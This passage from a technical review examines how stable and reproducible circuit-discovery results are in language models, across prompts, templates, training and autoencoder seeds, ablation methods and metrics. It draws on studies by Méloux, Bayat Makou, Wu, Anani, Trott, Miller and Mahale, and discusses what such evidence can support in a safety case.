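Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of data could settle its value. Méloux and colleagues, in their later work on variance, distinguish this from the instability caused by using too few prompts. More prompts reduce sampling error, but they can't distinguish between 85 circuits that are all perfect. A harder problem for a reviewer is that consistent results can hide non-identifiability. A discovery method that always breaks ties in the same way would return the same circuit every time, giving a perfect overlap of 1 between repetitions without revealing the other 84.

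Language models are very different from a six-neuron network, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in larger models, but they say that anyone who expects this should show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They also discuss the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts and controls the model well. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants to predict outputs, since any of the 85 circuits will do, but it doesn't help a developer who argues that the model uses one algorithm rather than another.

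### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models. They tested five models from Pythia, a family built for research, on a copying task. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target.

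They varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands matched for word length and a control condition that mixed them. For each model and condition, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran ACDC, the edge-deleting algorithm, on each. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 hours of GPU time.

The bands seemed to have their own circuits when compared by edge overlap. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. The gap in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Someone who looked only at edge overlap and circuit size could have reported that Pythia handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

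The gap was small compared with the variation within each band. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average index of 0.385, meaning they shared about 56% of their edges. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on prompts from another draw of the same band, its accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own draw.

Circuits also worked on other bands. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on the band they came from and 86% on the rest. But circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That may be right, but a developer using a circuit found on ordinary prompts to support a claim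 about unusual ones would have to base it on the 72% figure.

To locate the shared ability, the researchers sorted edges by how many of the five conditions each appeared in. The edges found in all five reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. But in the four larger models, adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. Edges found in only one condition scored zero by themselves, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three draws. When the researchers scored importance by a separate method, EAP-IG, these edges tended to rank at or beyond the cut-off, whereas the edges found in all five conditions ranked well inside it. Much of the disagreement between circuits was therefore about marginal edges, as one would expect if the teams' rankings agreed better than their lists.

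The researchers also tested whether a band's own edges mainly helped that band. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. In the largest model the gains were 75.6 and 73.3 percentage points, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest, 81% did. But in every model, the gain matches the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the researchers may have added everything outside the common core instead of just the edges unique to one band. If so, the test would still show that whole circuits transfer, but it would be weaker evidence about the unique edges.

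They also copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation, a mismatch they call "phantom specialization". The circuits largely support the same statement about the model. The edges common to all conditions include most of the heads in the textbook account of copying, in which some heads record which word came before each position and others use that record to find the earlier match and copy what followed it. The full circuits were also necessary, since disabling one while leaving the rest of the model running reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to one correct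 answer in 225 in the other six. A safeguard that disabled any one of these circuits would have stopped the copying on the test prompts, even though another team would have drawn the circuit differently.

Two circuits that perform the same function on average, with equal accuracy, can still fail on different inputs. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 78–93% of prompts. Pairs from the same band disagreed slightly more often than pairs from different bands, which counts against specialization.

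### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

A test that never finds differences would also have produced this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small models on a task with two rules and put a cue at the start of each prompt. Under one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the multilayer perceptrons in those layers did the reverse.

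On those six models, the same procedure found an average Jaccard index of 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Random circuits of these sizes would have averaged 0.141, so chance accounts for most of the overlap between circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

This shows that the test can detect a difference between mechanisms, but the two rules are about as different as mechanisms can be. A language model might treat rare words slightly differently without using a separate set of components for them, and the study had limited power to detect that. It had an 80% chance of detecting a band's advantage on its own prompts only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

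The researchers found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. They regard it as an artefact of replacing activity with values from corrupted prompts, because it vanished when they used zeros instead. That argument is weak for the three largest models, since zeros cut their accuracy almost to chance and left little room for any difference. When the researchers used average activity, the advantage was not significant in any model, but the share of the benefit that carried over in the largest model dropped to 66%. So there may still be a small real difference between bands. A difference that small would hardly matter to someone who wants to know how Pythia copies words, but it could matter to a safety case, which may concern failures much rarer than one in a hundred.

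The researchers repeated the main tests on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit carried over across bands, and only one model showed a significant advantage (1.9 points) on its own band. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger this time. Both tasks are simple, all the models belong to one family, and the study could not detect differences in which word positions use an edge or in the features inside a component.

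### Edges or components

The choice of unit can also make two circuits look the same. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected edge sends its normal values along all its outgoing edges, including those the algorithm rejected. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the component level.

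Accuracy can be much higher at source level than at edge level. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. In the smallest model, accuracy rose by 22 points. Two circuits that use the same components but connect them differently would get identical scores at source level, because the evaluation restores the same connections in both. A reviewer therefore needs to know the level at which a high faithfulness score was measured before treating it as evidence for a particular list of edges.

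### When the product matters more than the circuit

Developers sometimes want a circuit only as a step towards something else. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Its circuits consist of learned features instead of attention heads. An edge links two features in different layers if they are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. The steering vector for each layer is the average direction of the circuit's features in that layer.

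Saadatinia and colleagues built circuits twice for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, using a different random sample of example prompts each time. The two circuits for reducing toxic text had a Jaccard index of 0.77. For reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, the index was 0.58. The steering vectors agreed much better. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, even though the sycophancy circuits had less stable edges. They explain that averaging over many features makes the vector insensitive to which edges are in the circuit.

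Two draws on one model are weak evidence, and another of their experiments is less reassuring. They kept the examples of the unwanted behaviour fixed and changed only the contrast prompts. For toxicity, contrast prompts from general web text left almost no edges in common (an index of 0.07), but the vectors still had a similarity of 0.60 and steering still reduced toxicity. For sycophancy, even new contrast prompts from the same source lowered the similarity to 0.45, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. With unrelated text, the reduction fell to zero. A developer who relies on a steering vector would do better to rebuild it from new prompts and measure its effect again than to report how many edges the circuits share.

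## How much circuits change with the prompts and the training run

Researchers often report that a result holds "across seeds". A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so running a program twice with the same seed reproduces the same random choices. In circuit research, a seed can determine which prompts are drawn, any random steps in the discovery algorithm, or the random starting point of the model's training, in which case changing it produces a different model.

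Changing the prompt seed shows whether a circuit depends on the particular sentences in the sample. Changing the algorithm's seed shows whether rerunning the analysis on the same prompts gives the same circuit. Changing the training seed shows whether another model trained the same way would have the circuit. Testing the effect of one seed tells a team little about the effects of the other two.

Papers sometimes confuse variation between runs with variation between sets of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues as evidence that EAP-IG's circuits vary between runs on the same dataset. But EAP-IG is deterministic once its prompts are fixed. In Méloux and colleagues' resampling experiments, each seed selected a different set of prompts, so the experiments measured how much circuits depend on the prompts.

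### New prompts of the same kind

An edge's score varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on a task called Greater-Than, in which the model must finish a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. When they patched edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was about half the edge's mean score. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

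Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce this error to about 5% of the mean for a typical exact score and at least 10% for a typical EAP score. That is precise enough to tell an important edge from a trivial one, but not to rank two edges near the cut-off whose true scores differ by 2%.

Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects whole circuits by running EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer Meta model with about a billion parameters. They used Greater-Than, the name task and subject–verb agreement, and changed the prompts in three ways. They bootstrapped the original dataset, which means sampling from it with replacement, so that some prompts repeat and others are left out. They also generated new datasets of the same kind, and they paraphrased the prompts.

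| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index, all results | Mean over the five model–task pairs tested all three ways |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The first column of results is slightly misleading because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. On that task, GPT-2 small's circuit was the same single edge every time, and its perfect score of 1.00 raises the averages for the bootstrap and the new datasets but not for paraphrasing. The second column leaves the task out. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.43 means they share about 60% of their edges, and 0.75 means about 86%.

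It is odd that the bootstrap and the new datasets gave such different results, because resampling one dataset is meant to imitate drawing new ones. A bootstrap sample is less varied, since it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average, but the underlying datasets probably differed as well. On the name task, circuits in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but only 15% with new datasets, a difference that resampling alone is unlikely to produce. So neither 0.43 nor 0.75 isolates how much circuits depend on which prompts are drawn.

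The results also depend on the model. On the name task under the bootstrap, the mean index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. This may be partly because the Llama circuits had only about seven edges each, so a difference of one or two edges can change the index substantially. Two seven-edge circuits that share four edges, for example, have an index of 4/10. In the base Llama model, the index had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which suggests that some pairs of circuits nearly matched while others had almost nothing in common. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues saw the results fall into clusters, as if the method were finding one of several distinct circuits, which would be expected if the model has more than one valid circuit for the task.

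A circuit can have a high index and still match the full model poorly. On subject–verb agreement with new datasets, the Llama circuits had indices of 0.77 and 0.80, among the better results in the study, yet they disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of the prompts. This is why Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much both a circuit's error and its edges vary under the bootstrap.

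### New sentence structures

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) concluded that circuits can depend heavily on a prompt's template, nearly the opposite of the paraphrasing result, which seems to show that circuits hardly depend on wording. They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written from 30 templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the name task and Greater-Than, and in a small Pythia model.

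The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they compared different kinds of circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on whole datasets, so each of their circuits reflects an average over many prompts. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, so differences between prompts were not averaged out.

Generalizability theory shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the variance between edges is 4, the edge-by-template variance is 6, and there is no other error. If two teams each use one template, chosen separately, their edge scores should correlate at 4/10, or 0.40. If each team averages over 15 templates of its own, the error variance falls to 6/15, or 0.4, and the correlation rises to 4/4.4, or 0.91. If both teams use the same 15 templates, the correlation is 1, because template is then a fixed facet and affects both teams' scores identically. The model is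 equally sensitive to the template in all three cases. A new dataset from the same generator resembles the last case, since it changes the names and places but keeps the sentence frames.

The near-zero overlap also comes from subject–verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Its templates differ by more than style. After "The teacher next to the parents", the verb has to agree with the first noun, but after "The teachers said the parent", it has to agree with the nearest one. Wu and colleagues informally define a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with a single algorithm, and they conclude that the model uses redundant algorithms for one task. One could reasonably object that these templates are two different tasks.

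That reply works less well for the name task, where some templates differ only in whether the two people "went to" a place or "had a lot of fun at" it. In two other tasks, both Python code completion, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task. Each circuit contained about 5% of the graph. Random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03, so these overlapped much more than chance would predict, but they still differed substantially.

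For a safety claim, it matters more whether a circuit found with one wording works with another. In an example from Wu and colleagues, it doesn't. The circuits they found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong form. That lead was 7 points with the circuit found for that prompt, but with the circuit from the first prompt, the wrong form led by 22 points.

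This single case doesn't show how often such failures occur. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with modest overlap transferred well, but the researchers varied how common the words were and kept the prompt structure the same. Together, the two studies suggest that structure is a bigger risk than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every way of expressing the task. A circuit might still work on nearly all the wordings people use, but a developer who claims to have one should test it on templates that weren't used to find it.

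Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models, in which most weights are zero, would solve the problem. Some researchers train these models because they have smaller circuits, and a smaller circuit might mean that the model has merged its methods for different templates. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates. But they also had more overlap between different tasks, so they may have been reusing the few parts they had. When Wu and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one of similar quality, the sparse model had no more overlap between templates. It scored 0.31 against the ordinary model's 0.37 on one coding task, and both scored 0.39 on the other.

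### Why faithfulness can swing from prompt to prompt

Faithfulness varies between prompts even when a circuit is made for a single prompt. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.27. Adding more edges at one point raised this to about 80, although more edges should make a circuit more faithful.

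Most of the extreme unfaithfulness comes from dividing the circuit's error by the full model's effect, which is the change in the model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts. When that effect is close to zero, the division makes even a small error very large. Wu and colleagues found that most of the prompts with extreme unfaithfulness had effects close to zero, and that the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

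Some researchers recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing the circuit's total by the full model's, so that no single prompt can dominate. Suppose the full model's effects on two prompts are 4 and 0.05, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.55. Faithfulness is then 0.9 on the first prompt and 11 on the second, which average to about 6. Adding first gives 4.15/4.05, or 1.02, which is more sensible but hides that the circuit was too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other. A safety case may depend on behaviour under a few unusual prompts, so a reviewer would also want to see the absolute gap between the circuit and the full model on each prompt.

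### Scoring edges step by step

Wu and colleagues do offer a partial remedy for the instability caused by resampling. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average slope over several steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), pairs each slope with the change that happened during that step:

EAP-IG score = total change × average slope

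CEAP score = sum over all steps of (change in that step × slope in that step)

The two methods differ when an edge's value changes most where the output is insensitive to it. In an example from Wu and colleagues' proof, two edges contribute separately to the output as the input moves in three steps. The first edge's value rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the slope of the output with respect to that value is 1, then 0, then 1. Its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or about 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets about 1.11. The second edge's value rises by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so its contribution is 1, which both methods calculate correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although patching the second would change the output more.

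Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their contributions are additive. Components in a language model add their outputs to a shared total, but later components transform that total in non-additive ways, so the proof doesn't cover the whole model.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. For four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits from each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because ablating the rest of the model changes the path the activity follows, so scores computed along the original path no longer quite apply.

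They also ran this test on one template at a time. CEAP therefore makes a circuit less sensitive to which nouns or names the sentences contain, but it can't make the model use the same edges for two different sentence structures.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani and colleagues accept that the discovery algorithm is unstable and keep only the parts of its output that survive repeated changes to the dataset. Their procedure deletes each prompt at random with probability p, runs the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The procedure certifies an edge as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs (95%, say), after allowing for chance, and as outside the circuit if it is missing from more than that share. It abstains on all other edges, which stay out of the final circuit.

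The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, and the reasoning behind it is short. Suppose someone changes r of the prompts. All r of them drop out of a random sample with probability p^r, and when that happens the sample is the same as it would have been without the changes. The changes can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the runs. An edge that appeared in more than a share τ of the original runs will still appear in most of the new ones as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half. Rearranging gives the largest number of changes that the guarantee covers:

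r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 for image classifiers, which gives r = 1. For GPT-2 small, they deleted up to 99% of the prompts, and r reached 59. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and covers any kind of change, including replacing prompts with completely different sentences.

The guarantee covers limited edits to the developer's dataset, but not the case a reviewer cares about most, in which a second team draws its own prompts. The language datasets contained 100 prompts, and a new set would in effect replace all of them, which exceeds the guarantee's limit of 59.

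The theorem states that a certified edge would be certified again after the changes, but its proof shows only that the edge would still appear in a majority of runs. With p = 0.6, changing one prompt could cut the share of runs containing an edge from 95% to 55%. If rerun, the procedure would then abstain on that edge, and the edge would disappear from the published circuit.

The largest guarantees also depend on an extreme setting. If each of 100 prompts has a 99% chance of deletion, the average sample contains one prompt, and about 37% of samples contain none. Anani and colleagues don't explain how the discovery algorithm handles empty samples. If it returned an empty circuit for those samples, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, and the procedure could never certify that an edge belongs to the circuit.

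The circuits did perform well in practice. On the name task, the certified circuit matched EAP-IG's accuracy with 58% fewer edges. On a harder version of the task, with distracting clauses added to the test prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for EAP-IG. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each task and reported the best result. Abstaining is useful however strong the guarantee is, because a list of edges selected in almost every subsample, with a second list of doubtful ones, gives a reviewer more information than one list with a sharp cut-off.

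Unlike EAP-IG, this procedure uses a random seed, which determines the deletions. Anani and colleagues ran it with 40 different seeds for each of 100 image classes, and the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. Such high agreement is unsurprising with 1,000 random samples per run. The test used the same images each time, so it doesn't show how much the circuits would change with different ones.

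### Training the model again

Two models with the same design and training data but different random seeds may behave almost identically while their parts are arranged differently. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a team that finds two attention heads in the fourth layer of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns. The team should not expect the heads with the same numbers to do this in a retrained copy, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. A Jaccard index between the circuits of two training runs therefore means little unless someone first matches the heads in one model to those in the other.

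A broader claim could carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. They might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts of the model in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. Trott regards the first as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the others as additional evidence. Researchers who report a circuit in one model could then state which of these correspondences they expect to hold in others.

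Trott tested two of the five, timing and depth, on one of the simplest known mechanisms, heads that attend to the word just before the current one. The copying mechanism that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied depends on such heads. The Pythia family includes nine training runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with copies saved at different stages of training. Trott gave all 36 models passages from ten short stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the preceding word.

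The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion words and word fragments. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention across all the models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. Their location was less consistent. In some runs of the smallest model, the strongest heads were in the third of its six layers, and in others the fourth.

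Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the growth curves of any two runs of the same size. Curves that all start low and rise to a plateau will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail, so this figure is weaker evidence than the similar starting point. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention and did not disable them to test their effect, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job in every model. It was also meant to be an easy case, with a simple mechanism, one family of models and the same training data. If mechanisms can change layers even here, there is little reason to assume that a more complicated circuit will stay in the same layers.

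### When the training run counts as error

Whether this variation matters depends on the claim. A safety case usually concerns one deployed model with one set of weights. For such a case, the developer doesn't need to show that a retrained copy would have the same circuit, because a circuit that exists only in the deployed model is still a fact about that model.

The training run becomes a random facet when the claim extends to models that nobody has examined. A developer might claim that its training method reliably produces models with a certain safeguard, apply a finding from a small model to a larger one, or retrain a model and keep relying on the old evidence. In each case, evidence from a single training run has a sample size of one.

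Trott considers the objection that claims about what carries over between models are unnecessary, because researchers can use automated tools to rerun the analysis on every new model. Trott replies that a theory of what carries over would still be scientifically valuable, but for a safety case the objection is mostly right. Rerunning the analysis is a safer basis for a claim about a new model than any general rule researchers now have. Most developers also could not measure the variation between training runs, because training a large model several times would be extremely expensive.

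But some tools for studying a model are also trained. One is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label the features by looking at the text that activates them. Many newer circuits, including those in *CircuitSteer*, consist of learned features. The autoencoder starts from random weights, so its seed can affect which features it learns even when the model and the data stay the same.

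In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one comparison, with about 131,000 features learned from part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. They found that features varied with the seed in three language models and several autoencoder designs, although some designs were more stable than others. They concluded that the features usefully divide up the model's activity, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

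Later work suggests that better design can help. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues matched the features from separate training runs and reported an average similarity of 0.80 for a well-chosen design. This doesn't contradict the 30%, which is the share of features that count as matching, because an average of 0.80 can include many features with no good match.

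The autoencoder's seed is therefore a random facet even when the model is fixed. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed's features to another's, and a second team would almost certainly use a different seed. A developer who reports a feature from a single autoencoder has sampled only one seed.

An exception is when the developer installs a particular autoencoder as part of a monitoring system. The claim is then about that autoencoder, whose seed is fixed along with the model's, so reviewers can assess how well the monitor works without asking whether another training run would have produced the same features.

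Differences between training runs weaken claims that something is absent more than claims that it is present. If a feature that responds to deceptive text turns up in one autoencoder and not in another, researchers can still test whether it affects the model's behaviour. A developer who finds no such feature might cite this as evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, but an autoencoder trained with another seed might have learned one. The developer would need to train several autoencoders and search them all, and even then they might all miss the same feature.

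## How much findings depend on the metric and method

A second team could use the developer's model, prompts and random seeds and still report a different circuit if it chose a different method or metric. It might replace ablated activations with zeros instead of averages, or measure success by accuracy instead of logit difference. Researchers have published work using each of these options, so a reviewer couldn't dismiss either team as careless.

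Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to how the test is designed. They broke the design into six decisions: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to substitute, which word positions to ablate, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choice on all six.

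### The same circuit at 87% and 150%

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the 26-head circuit for the name task at 87% by replacing the activity of the heads outside it with averages. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit by ablating edges instead of heads, the figure rose to almost 150%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does. They report this result in a forum post also titled *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*.

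Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads, so the edge test is closer to their claim than a test of whole heads, which also restores connections that the circuit leaves out.

Other changes lowered the score, such as ablating at every word position or taking values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average. The circuit also scored higher on sentences where the repeated name came first. The score depended on the number of prompts averaged too, and Miller and colleagues could reproduce the original 87% only by averaging over a few.

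Another circuit, in a Pythia model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when the substituted values came from another prompt. That prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so its values pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Substituting averages only removes the information, which leaves a fully ablated model's accuracy at chance, about one third.

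Miller and colleagues argue that often none of these methods is wrong, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny model built to run a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only each character's position in the sequence. The third character is third in every prompt, so replacing this edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and a method that swaps values leaves the edge out. Replacing the value with zeros erases the position and breaks the program, so a method that uses zeros has to keep the edge.

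This explains the odd result from Conmy and colleagues, whose algorithm did poorly on such toy models when it swapped in values from another prompt but perfectly when it used zeros. They had scored it against a list of edges that is correct only for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the list that is correct for swapped values, and made every method ablate edges, all three discovery methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

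The same thing happens in the name task. If ablated activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but averages over similar sentences preserve that behavior, so the circuit needs only the parts that choose between the names. A commenter on the forum post argued that any clearly stated question has a correct ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed. They also agreed with a comment that averaging over ordinary web text should work about as well as zeros. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description of a method unless the team says what it averaged over.

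### Three edges in common

Méloux and colleagues tested how much these settings change the circuit itself. They ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the one most typical of the set.

On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges. One configuration differed from it in two settings. It took its substitute values from a corrupted prompt instead of an average, and combined each edge's scores across prompts by taking the median instead of the sum. It returned 10 edges, three of which were also in the median circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits performed almost equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

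Most of the difference came from the switch to the median. When Méloux and colleagues changed only the substitute values, they got 16 edges and an index of 0.57, so all 16 must have been among the original 28. An edge that matters a great deal on only a few prompts can score high under a sum but not under a median.

The lowest overlap for this model was 0.071, on the name task, where a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared one edge. This is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the full model on most prompts. Two other configurations returned the same six edges, but their measured errors were 69% and 82%, presumably because each tested the circuit with a different kind of ablation.

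GPT-2 small was less sensitive to some of these settings. On the name task, Méloux and colleagues found the same 20-edge circuit whether they used sums or medians, and whether they used averages or corrupted prompts. But a variant of EAP-IG that takes its steps between internal activations instead of inputs found a circuit with about the same error and only five edges, one of which was among the 20. A team can't assume that a setting won't matter in one model because it made no difference in another.

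Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small by varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. All the circuits therefore left out the same roughly 99% of edges, but they differed in which of the remaining edges they included.

They also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the input, and the circuit they found changed with the strength of the noise. They point out that changing the strength changes the question, because the parts of a model that respond to a small disturbance may not be those that respond to a large one.

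### From 15,840 analyses to nine statements

A regulator would probably read a sentence or two about a circuit and never see its edges. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether such sentences still hold when the method changes. The study is a multiverse analysis, a design from psychology in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis instead of choosing one. Mahale registered the plan before the main run, which used the name task in GPT-2 small.

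The grid combined seven choices:

- seven objectives for scoring edges
- seven kinds of ablation
- four kinds of corrupted prompt
- four metrics for testing the circuit
- three thresholds for how well it must do
- two versions of the prompts
- five seeds, each drawing a different sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Two of the ablations don't use corrupted prompts, so there were 22 pairings of ablation and corruption instead of 28, and 18,480 combinations in all. One of the seven objectives always crashed the software, which left 15,840.

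For each combination, the procedure scored the edges and searched for a circuit of between 10 and 10,000 edges that met the threshold. It found such a circuit in 7,561 cases. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might put in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. In the main version, the statement describes the behaviour as mainly in the early, middle or late layers and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements. Mahale didn't use a language model to write them because variation in its output would have been mixed up with variation in the circuits.

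The main result is the flip rate, F, which is the chance that two different analyses drawn at random give different statements:

F = 1 − [sum over statements of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of analyses that produced a particular statement and N is the total number of analyses. If six of ten analyses give "late layers" and four give "early layers", the fraction of pairs that agree is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 0.47. F is therefore 0.53, so a random pair is more likely to disagree than agree even with a 60% majority. With nine equally common statements, F would be about 0.89.

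Mahale found a flip rate of 0.732. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that it was sparse and in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Removing circuit size from the statement lowered the flip rate to 0.57. An even simpler version, meant for a person affected by the system's decision, allowed only two possible statements and had a flip rate of 0.40. The circuits behind the statements had a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

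### How much of the disagreement is about size?

A third of these circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of the edges in the whole graph. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller.

Given Mahale's counts for each size, the median index would have been only 0.05 even if every smaller circuit had been contained in every larger one and circuits of equal size had been identical. The reported median of 0.04 is therefore almost no evidence that the methods picked different edges. However, the pairs of equal size show that they did. These make up about a fifth of all pairs, and only about one in 20 of them had an index above 0.8, the tentative minimum that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit.

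Circuit size also affects the statements. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the most common statement, and they account for most of the 3,107 analyses that produced it. That agreement means little, because a circuit that touches all 156 heads and perceptrons can produce only one statement, whichever edges it contains. The two most common statements, which Mahale says contradict each other, may both be true if the ten most influential edges are near the output and a circuit a thousand times larger reaches back into the early layers.

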